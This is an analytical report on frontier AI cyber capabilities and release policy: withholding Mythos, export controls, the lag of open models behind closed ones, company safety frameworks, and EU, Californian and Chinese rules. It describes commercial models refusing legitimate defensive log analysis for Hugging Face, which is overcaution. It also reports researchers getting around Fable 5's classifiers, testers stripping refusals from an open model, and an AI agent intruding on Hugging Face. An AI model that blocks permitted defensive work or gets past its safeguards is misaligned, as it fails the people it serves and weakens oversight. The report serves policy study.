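Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* called the project a "fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticized Anthropic for not releasing its data. Keeping unrepaired flaws secret is normal practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking the project's totals. There is some independent evidence of Mythos's skill. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network.

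### The public version and the export order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of Glasswing partners. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Smaller AI systems, called classifiers, check requests to Fable 5 and block those that might help an attacker, and a weaker Claude model answers instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. Fortune (2026) reported that in Anthropic's early data, at least 95% of sessions never switched to the weaker model.

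Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

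The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same single demonstration of an attack. If so, Amazon's finding added almost no risk. A senior official instead blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

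Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also interrupts ordinary programming more often. The company promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to vetted partners.

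The order took effect within hours because both models were closed, whereas no such order could have withdrawn Kimi K2.7. It also stopped some defenders, the Glasswing partners, from using Mythos 5, although they kept Mythos Preview. The government restored access for a group of American organisations on 26 June, but foreign partners had to wait longer. By October, Anthropic was offering its strongest models, with fewer blocks, to security professionals who qualified for one of three levels of access.

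### How far the open models trailed

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* measures how long open models take to reach the cyber skills of closed ones, using two kinds of test from the summer of 2026. The first was a set of 70 separate tasks, from simple ones to problems that need an expert with ten years' experience, with five attempts at each. On these, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it.

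In the second kind of test, models tried to break into a simulated network. The main network, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step attack path, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours to complete. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI trusts this comparison less because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks, and because a model may stop for lack of persistence rather than lack of skill.

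AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in most of 2025. Open models were also cheaper. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with the older Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI warned that the lag shows how fast open models reached the February 2026 level, and does not predict how soon they would match the much larger jump that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April.

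Tests of Kimi K3 gave an early indication. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot published the weights. They tested the model on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome and measures how far a model gets towards a working attack when it already knows about the flaw. The leading models' average score comes from The Decoder.

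| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench flaws that gave full control | no figure | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| The Last Ones, average step reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| The Last Ones, complete runs (of 10) | no figure | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 was far behind on every measure, but it completed the simulation The Last Ones once, three and a half months after Anthropic announced the first model to do so. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks without human help once someone had given it a way in. Real networks are harder to attack because they have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacks.

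K3's built-in safeguards never stopped it from attempting the offensive work in these tests. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions keep them on. The gap between what an ordinary user can get from K3 and from a closed American model is therefore smaller than the table suggests. Stronger refusals in K3 would have helped only somewhat, since users could have removed them.

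### Whom withholding delays

Withholding a model delays only the people who cannot get a substitute. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds a mathematical model from this observation. In it, a laboratory has an AI system that is useful for both attack and defence, and three groups could use it. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal weights, distil a closed model or turn to a foreign one. Defenders are spread across many organisations, often with little money, and have fewer ways to get a substitute. Casual attackers have almost none and attack only when access is easy.

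Under restriction, each group gets a substitute at a random time. Commey assumes a constant rate, λ, so the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). Publication gives everyone the model immediately. Its effect on a group's expected capability at time *t* is therefore

gain from release = *q* × e^(−λ*t*),

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With *q* set at 1 for everyone, the gains after one year are:

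| Group | Rate per year | Average wait | Has a substitute within a year | Release adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50 |
| Casual attackers | near 0 | very long | almost never | nearly 1 |

Commey chose these rates as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. Whenever attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders, and defenders gain more from release. The second result fails if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense, which at these rates means about 1.28 times as useful. Commey's main example sets the ratio at 1.16, which narrows the gap between the gains to 0.43 for attackers and 0.47 for defenders.

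Counting casual attackers can reverse the conclusion. If a unit of capability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a sophisticated attacker's, release adds 0.50 of protection and 0.39 of harm, for a net benefit of 0.11. But casual attackers gain nearly 1 unit of capability, so release makes security worse if each unit does more than about a ninth as much harm in their hands as in a sophisticated attacker's. It might well do less, because a model is only part of a threat. Webster points out that Anthropic's alarming results came from skilled experts using Mythos with enormous computing power.

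The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 shows how restrictions can hinder defenders. An AI agent had broken into some of the company's systems. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. The commercial models they tried refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Commey cautions that one incident cannot show how often such refusals happen.

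### The release threshold

Withholding prevents less harm the faster sophisticated attackers find substitutes, so there may be a speed above which release is better. Commey discounts the future at a rate ρ of 0.35 a year, which makes harm a year away count about 70% as much as harm today. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, the share of these attackers' harm that happens despite withholding is

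λ / (λ + ρ).

At a rate of 0.95 this is 73%, so withholding prevents the other 27%.

Suppose these attackers would do 100 units of harm if they had the model from the start. Release would also improve defence and widen use, but it would allow casual misuse and make the model impossible to recall. If these other effects add up to a net benefit of 20 units, withholding is better, because it prevents 27 units of harm at the attackers' rate of 0.95 a year. It stays better until that rate reaches 1.4 a year, an average wait of less than nine months. If the net benefit is 30 units, the threshold drops to 0.82 a year, so release is better at 0.95.

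There may be no threshold. If casual misuse makes the other effects of release a net loss, release is worse than withholding however quickly state hackers find substitutes. If a hostile state already has an equally good model, withholding another does not stop it, and the case for withholding rests on casual misuse and the harm of an irreversible release.

### A head start for defenders

Anthropic's approach resembles another policy in Commey's model, in which selected defenders get the AI model first and everyone else gets it later. The head start works only if the defenders finish putting protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at rate μ and the period lasts τ years, the probability of this is

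μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)).

| Length of early access | Defenders average 5 months, attackers 13 months | Defenders average 2 years, attackers 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 42% | 8% |
| 6 months | 60% | 10% |
| 1 year | 70% | 11% |
| No limit | 72% | 11% |

Extending the period soon stops helping, because attackers get a substitute in the meantime. Faster repairs help much more. Anthropic found that serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, not counting the time needed to check and report them or the time users take to install the update. The first column of percentages probably fits large companies that control their own software, while the second may be closer for hospitals with old equipment and some volunteer projects.

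### Four policies, each best somewhere

Commey then compares four policies in a fuller version of the model, where a large gap between attackers and defenders does disproportionate harm. In the main example, early access for 1.72 years narrowly beats immediate release with safeguards. The scores have no natural unit, and less negative scores are better. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions and counted how often each policy came first.

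| Policy | Score in the main example | Best in | Tends to be best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access for defenders, then open weights | −1.07 | 31% | Casual misuse is high but wide access also helps defence |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% | Casual misuse is moderate |
| Controlled access only | −1.46 | 18% | Casual misuse is severe and attackers find substitutes slowly |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.96 | 7% | Casual misuse is very low |

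Safeguards can be worth including even though experts can remove them, because they discourage casual attackers. The percentages depend on the ranges Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 32% of cases with wider ranges, almost as often as open release with safeguards, but in only 8% with narrower ranges.

The level of casual misuse affected the case for controlled access more than the attackers' speed did. Controlled access was best in 3% of the combinations with the least casual misuse and 38% of those with the most. It was best in 25% of the combinations with the slowest attackers and 13% of those with the fastest. A company therefore has a stronger argument for withholding a model if it can show that many new people would misuse it than if it points to foreign spies.

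These rankings include benefits and harms to everyone, but a company mainly considers its own. Commey notes that withholding a model protects subscription revenue whether or not it makes anybody safer, so a company may withhold too much. It may also publish too much if a free model turns a competitor's product into a commodity and the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### When substitutes arrive for everyone at once

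The constant rates fit open-weight releases poorly because they imply that a group that has waited a year is no more likely to get a substitute next month than a group that has just started looking. If an equally good open model instead always appears after six months, publishing at the start accounts for all of every group's capability at three months and none of it at twelve. Under the constant rates, the figure for sophisticated attackers falls more gradually, from 0.79 at three months to 0.39 at twelve. If open models arrive on a regular schedule, withholding is very effective until an equally good one appears, so defenders have something close to a deadline.

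Commey also assumes that each group's waiting time is independent of the others', and acknowledges this as a limitation, since one published model ends the wait for attackers and defenders together. If a public open release arrives at a rate of 0.60 a year and serves everybody, while private routes add 0.35 for sophisticated attackers and 0.10 for defenders, the total rates are still 0.95 and 0.70. Releasing the withheld model therefore still adds 0.39 to the attackers' chance of access after a year and 0.50 to the defenders'. But the chance that the attackers have a substitute by then and the defenders do not falls from 30% to 15%, because the two groups now often get one on the same day.

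The change is just as large for casual attackers, who can also download the public model. The capability they gain from release after a year drops from nearly 1 to 0.55. So when open models follow closely, the strongest argument for withholding weakens every month.

A benchmark lag of four to seven months does not measure λ. Commey's model assumes a group either has a substitute or lacks one, but K3 is only a partial substitute. It could sometimes get through a whole simulated network, yet it never gained full control of a target in ExploitBench. Many small defenders also lack the hardware to run K3.

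### What the months were worth

By September, Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5.3, which roughly matched Mythos Preview. Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the best closed models on its combined index of cyber tests (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*), while the congressional comparison implied a lag of about five months. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Zhipu had one in about three months.

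Lambert argued in early October that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3 appeared. A wave of critical flaws in widely used software followed, which people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), he largely stood by his view but admitted he was nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period of repairs rather than a collapse. Finding a flaw is only one step towards harming someone, and much of the October news was about flaws that defenders were already fixing.

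The quiet September is weak evidence about what would have happened if Mythos Preview had been released in April. By the time GLM-5.3 appeared, companies had spent five months repairing flaws that Mythos Preview had found, so September may have been calm because withholding the model worked. But attackers also need time to learn to use a new model, so the calm does not prove that the repairs prevented attacks. Even well-maintained software remained vulnerable after the repairs. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to build a working attack on Firefox months after Mozilla's 271 repairs.

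Closed models have meanwhile improved. On 1 December, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had broken into AISI's hardest simulated network in every completed run. That network has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted route in. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in the summer, had failed every time. If open models stay about six months behind, defenders have until roughly the middle of 2027 to prepare for one that can do the same.

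Withholding Mythos gave defenders about five months before open models followed, and Anthropic could not have made that period much longer on its own. The time was very useful to Mozilla and to large companies that could repair their own code quickly. It was less useful to the volunteer maintainers who were still working through Anthropic's reports, and to the many organisations that never had access to the model.

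## Safety rules that depend on what competitors release

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos when no competitor had published a comparable model. The large American developers have also written down what they might do if someone else releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to lower its requirements, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone. Google warns that some precautions lose much of their value if other companies skip them.

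### OpenAI's clause

The most explicit rule is in the 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks. OpenAI distinguishes High capability, which makes an existing danger significantly worse, from Critical capability, which creates a new kind of danger. A model with High capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development.

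If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the level it requires of itself. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and it accepts three conditions:

- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must announce the change publicly.
- Its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

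Competitors' models can also affect OpenAI's decisions without OpenAI formally using the clause or announcing anything. Its safety advisers consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A dangerous open model raises that baseline, so it could make weaker safeguards look sufficient.

Critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classified a model as Critical for the first time, still using the existing framework.

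### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Anthropic's earlier safety promise did not mention competitors. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risks "below acceptable levels". According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version, from 2023, included a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards were not ready in time.

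On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It now separates the measures it expects to take regardless of what other companies do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

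Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, contains two promises to delay "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

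Neither promise applies if even one competitor is careless, because Anthropic is then neither the sole leader nor competing only with careful companies. Anthropic made clear in an April 2026 revision that it may still choose to pause, but it has not promised to do so in that case.

Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse regardless of what competitors do. If it justifies a decision mainly by its marginal risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to press for regulation. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company's public mission, must then approve the report, which otherwise needs approval only from the chief executive and one other officer.

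*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new policy by someone at Anthropic, says that earlier versions already allowed the company to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. The old commitments were therefore weaker than many readers had thought, but Anthropic would have had to revise its policy openly to drop them. Under the new policy, a competitor's behaviour can release Anthropic from commitments without any revision.

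### Google's warning

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) refers to "certain mitigations whose social value is significantly reduced if not broadly applied", the same words Google had used in September 2025. When it published version 2.0 in February 2025, Google gave security as an example, calling it a "collective-action problem" (Google DeepMind, 2025). If one company guards its weights well and another leaves similar weights exposed, thieves will take the second company's. Google also warned in version 2.0 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

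This gives Google a reason to relax a safeguard but, unlike OpenAI's clause, doesn't list conditions for doing so. An outside review, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, approved of the update overall but found that Google still relies on its own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

| Company | Version | If a competitor releases a comparable model without safeguards | Earlier position |
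|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | May lower its requirements, on conditions | No such clause in 2023 |
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Promises to delay highly capable models no longer apply; existing chemical and biological protections stay | Until February 2026, a promise that did not depend on competitors |
| Google | 3.1, April 2026 | Some precautions lose value, with no fixed consequence | Same wording in September 2025 |

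All of these policies are voluntary, and few of the companies that publish the strongest open models had one when the clauses were being written. In late 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed twelve developers with published policies, none of them Chinese. The Chinese developer Zhipu has since helped write a framework for open-weight models.

### The EU AI Act and downloaded weights

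The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. The European Commission counts uploading weights for public download as doing so. So in principle, the Act covers a Chinese developer that uploads its weights but has no office or paying customer in Europe.

Developers of open-source models do not have to write technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

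The exemption does not extend to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer of such a model must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. By the rough estimate used earlier, Kimi K3 took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so Moonshot would have these duties. DeepSeek trained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

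6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

a third of the limit. The Commission can also designate a model below the limit if it judges the model equally dangerous.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order them to withdraw a model. A fine is hard to collect from a company with no assets in Europe, and withdrawing a model does not affect copies people have already downloaded.

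The duties can pass to a company within the EU's reach. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU from its release, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there counts as the model's provider. So does a company that modifies a model using more than a third of the computing that went into training it. That second rule doesn't cover the cheapest and most dangerous modifications. The testers who removed most of the refusals from Zhipu's model spent an estimated $4,400 on computing. At $2 an hour and 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, that buys about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the threshold for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

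From 9 December 2026, new EU product-liability rules will also let injured people seek compensation from a manufacturer that built a defective free component into its product. A European business that sells a service based on K3 therefore has good reason to test it. If a criminal downloads K3 and runs it privately, there is no business to hold responsible, and the police have to find the criminal.

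### The Code of Practice

Developers can voluntarily sign the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and the Commission's first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. For open models, the Code concentrates on safeguards before release and on warning the companies that build on those models, according to Özcan and colleagues.

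The Code lets a developer do less testing if its model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model. The reference model must have been on the market before the Code appeared or have gone through a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about the reference model and have no reason to think its risks are unacceptable. A careless competitor's latest release does not meet these conditions, so a developer cannot use it to justify less testing.

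Another comparison in the Code pushes standards up. Signatories must have a "state-of-the-art" safety framework. In a template for such frameworks, METR (2025) interprets this as a duty to meet and exceed best practice. If one company finds a better safeguard, the others have to consider it.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. It does not require a particular level of safety, so a company could presumably write a framework whose safeguards depend on what competitors release, and legally act on it.

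OpenAI instead left the clause out of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document dated 28 May 2026 that it wrote for SB 53 and the EU Code. In it, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above acceptable levels. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard under the *Preparedness Framework*, it might therefore still break its legal commitments. This protection is limited, because OpenAI decides what risk is acceptable and can amend the document if it publishes and justifies important changes within 30 days.

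SB 53 also limits the use of marginal-risk arguments. A developer may disregard the danger from information its model provides only if people can already find that information in a source other than an AI model, so a developer cannot disregard the danger of its model explaining how to make a weapon just because a competitor's chatbot already does.

The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, well above the estimate for K3, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Moonshot's was about $300 million in June 2026. Even if a Chinese developer exceeded both thresholds, California would struggle to collect a penalty from a company with no business there. The law also places no duty on a cloud company that hosts downloaded weights.

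| Rule | Does it cover Moonshot's release of K3? | Who else could be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the estimate above, but hard to enforce | Companies that retrain it heavily, or that sell products using it after the developer has excluded the EU |
| EU Code of Practice | Only if Moonshot signs | Nobody |
| SB 53 | No, K3 is too small | Nobody |

Regulators can reach OpenAI much more easily. It names OpenAI Ireland Limited as responsible for its models in the EU and OpenAI OpCo LLC as responsible under SB 53. The rules therefore burden companies that openly sell access in Europe and America more than a company that uploads model weights and does no other business there.

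### What an exemption for openness changes

The EU's exemption gives developers a reason to publish, and Qiu and colleagues calculate when it works. In their game, a regulator sets a threshold θ on the scale of openness from 0 to 1 and a penalty *p* for any model below it. The penalty represents the duties that open models escape. A developer then decides how open to make its model, and a specialist company adapts it and shares the revenue. The developer opens the model only if the penalty is at least

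*p* = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − *c*)α₁.

Here δ is the developer's share of the revenue, α₀ and α₁ are the model's performance before and after the specialist's work, ε is the gain in reputation, and *c* is the cost of running the model. The ratio α₀/α₁ reflects the cost of documenting and releasing an open model.

Suppose δ is 0.5, ε is 0.1, *c* is 0.05 and performance stays at 1. The necessary penalty is then 1.35θ. With a penalty of 0.5, the developer accepts a threshold of 0.2, which needs only 0.27. It rejects a threshold of 0.6, which needs 0.81, so it keeps the model closed and pays. A model five times as good needs a penalty five times as large. (These figures hold the revenue share fixed, although the two companies bargain over it in the full game.)

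A stricter definition of open source can produce less openness. If regulators demand the training data as well as the weights, a developer with a strong model may stop trying to qualify, which leaves both the developer and the specialist company that improves the model worse off than without the rule. If the threshold and the penalty are both very high, the developer withdraws the model altogether. A moderate rule can benefit both companies when the model is weak, because the specialist improves it so much, but when the model is strong, the rule can at best move money from the developer to the specialist.

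The EU's approach fits this result fairly well, since the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, where it would have the least effect and might do the most harm. But Qiu and colleagues leave safety risks and competition between developers out of their calculations. Their results help predict what developers will release, but they don't show whether the public should want those releases.

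### How marginal risk can ratchet

Suppose a rule lets each new model carry at most 3 more units of risk than the latest rival model. Five companies release models in turn, each adding 2 units. Every release complies with the rule, but total risk rises by 10 units. If regulators had instead applied the limit of 3 to the total increase since the start, the second release would have broken the rule by bringing the total to 4.

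Safeguards can weaken in the same way. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of harmful requests and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards to 70% and still be more protective. If the competitor then dropped to 40%, OpenAI could go down to 50%. Its promise not to meaningfully increase overall risk is meant to prevent this, but the promise works poorly if OpenAI judges each reduction separately, because each is compared with a level of risk that the previous one already raised.

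Measuring risk against a fixed baseline removes much of the problem. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI measures how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic suggests comparing against a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 cannot change either baseline, so it cannot make a dangerous model count as harmless. The release can still affect which safeguards a company chooses after recognising the danger.

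Judging by total risk also has a serious drawback, because it burdens the careful developer and may prevent nothing. In the example, a company that respects the fixed limit cancels the second release and gives up the revenue. If a competitor publishes an equivalent model five months later, the cancellation has delayed 2 units of risk by five months. Anthropic adds that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", while careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the best models.

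That argument is strongest when an equivalent model is certain to appear soon, and the short lag of open models often suggests that one will. Its weakness is that every company can use it at the same time. Each of the five companies in the example could truthfully say that the others would go ahead anyway, and the total would still rise by 10.

A competitor's open release is a better reason to release a model than to remove a safeguard. A company that withholds a model loses all the revenue from it, whereas one that keeps a filter on a closed model mostly loses some harmless requests that the filter blocks by mistake. The filter still stops people who lack the skill or hardware to run the open alternative.

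### Weakened promises and weakened safeguards

Anthropic's policy change is the best-documented case of a company weakening a safety commitment because of competition, and the company itself gave that reason. The commitment it changed was about future models, and it wrote that the situation it feared, in which careful companies pause while careless ones race ahead, "has not yet arisen". There is no public evidence that Anthropic removed a safeguard from a model because a competitor had released a model without it.

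OpenAI would have to announce any use of its clause, and it has not announced any. Özcan and colleagues report that Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 without publishing an assessment under its own safety framework. However, Meta had never promised to publish one, and there is no evidence that a competitor's release was the reason it didn't.

In the second half of 2026 the leading companies became more cautious, even though anyone could download K3 from July and GLM-5.3 from September. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in August, kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on hold and strengthened its monitoring. On 30 September Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). In November Anthropic paused the general release of new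 advanced models, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Anthropic could also have used marginal risk in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), but the eight main claims in the report's argument about misaligned models are about the company's own models and precautions, not competitors. One of them is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low.

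Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that competition can even strengthen safeguards. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after hearing this from a few people. He has an obvious stake in this account, and he accepts that commercial pressure to lower standards is also "very real".

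The companies' caution in 2026 does not yet disprove the prediction that open releases will weaken safeguards. The models they held back were stronger than any open model, so no competitor's release had met the condition their policies set for relaxing safeguards. Once an open model matches Astra, OpenAI will have to decide whether the safeguards it built for a Critical model are still worth keeping when people can download a similar model without them.

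## China's 2026 draft export controls on model weights

Most of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies that American and European regulators have little power over. The Chinese government can regulate these companies easily, and in October 2026 it proposed export controls that cover large AI models. But it promised that companies could keep publishing weights almost automatically.

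### The July talks and the proposals for tiers

China's Ministry of Commerce met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu in June and early July 2026 to discuss limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. Officials were considering limits on both open and closed models, though these might apply only to future models. They also discussed making the leak or theft of AI technology an offence under the national security law, and restricting who could invest in AI start-ups.

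Two of the sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Claude Mythos against Chinese interests. Beijing had also spent months trying to stop AI companies and their technology from moving abroad. In April the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up founded in China.

Despite the talks, Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights later in July, a day ahead of schedule. Cheung and Wang note that OpenAI's Dean Ball was surprised that Beijing allowed it. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says that leaders of Chinese AI labs reported no government pressure to close their models, but suggests that their consensus on openness may be less durable than they think. Late in July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* reported that the next revision of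 China's catalogue of controlled technologies could include limits, and that companies had warned regulators against going too far.

Chinese legal scholars had already suggested how such limits might work. In May, at a meeting convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- Companies would only have to file a notice before publishing basic, general-purpose technology.
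- Frontier technology would face real export controls and a security assessment.
- Companies would in principle not publish core technology that affects national security, or would do so only within strict limits.

Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a list of models that nobody may publish. The list would include any model whose weights could help someone work out how to make the components of biological or chemical weapons, or find flaws in computer systems. Read literally, the second criterion would already cover most strong programming models.

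### What took effect on 16 October

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement No. 48 on 16 October 2026. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), combines draft export controls, which the ministries could still change, with a registration duty that took effect that day.

The draft would revise the catalogue of technologies that companies may not export at all or may export only with a licence. It would add 40 technologies, 23 in AI and the rest in biomedicine and solar power. Of the 40, 14 would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Xinhua. The public had until 15 November to comment, and the announcement gave no date for the final version.

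The registration duty lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. A company must register on a ministry website before it exports any of the listed technologies, and exports already under way count too. The duty applies when a company:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad;
- licenses technology from China for use abroad;
- comes under foreign ownership or control, if it owns the technology;
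- does anything else for which the ministry specifically requires registration.

Each exporter has to judge for itself whether its technology is on the list. The form asks who is exporting, who will receive the technology, in which country, for what purpose and at roughly what price. These questions suit an ordinary sale. The duty also seems to apply to a company that posts weights on Hugging Face, since it is licensing people abroad to use them, but the company can't name the recipients and the price is zero.

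On 22 October Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, reported the first registrations. It said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the process and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*). Neither company immediately replied to Reuters. ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's models had been available abroad for years, so the registration did not open a new market to the company.

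The announcement requires companies to register but does not mention approval, whereas the account Yuyuan Tantian described registration as a way of obtaining a right. If officials share that view, they could delay a release by leaving a registration incomplete. They evidently did not do so here, since both companies finished registering within a week.

### Three tests for a restricted model

The draft would restrict any large model that met at least one of three tests, which Stan takes from the Yuyuan Tantian post. Kimi K3 meets at least one, and DeepSeek R1 probably meets none.

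| Test | Limit | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 10²⁶ FLOP | About 1.9 × 10²⁵ (rough estimate) | About 3.3 × 10²⁴ for its base model |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | 2.8 trillion | 671 billion |
| Ability | Global top ten | Third on one index in July 2026 | Long since overtaken |

K3 meets the size test, and its third place in July would also have met the ability test if officials had used that index. It would have met the training test only if Moonshot had trained it on about 160 trillion tokens. The controls would not apply to K3 because its weights were public before October, but they would matter for a successor of the same size.

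The size test is easy to check but is a poor measure of danger. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters at each step, and a developer could build an equally capable model with fewer parameters in total. The ability test would cover such a model, but its result depends on who ranks the models and whether five versions of Claude count as one entry or five. It also becomes harder to meet as foreign models improve. If American companies filled the top ten, a Chinese model could keep getting more dangerous without meeting it.

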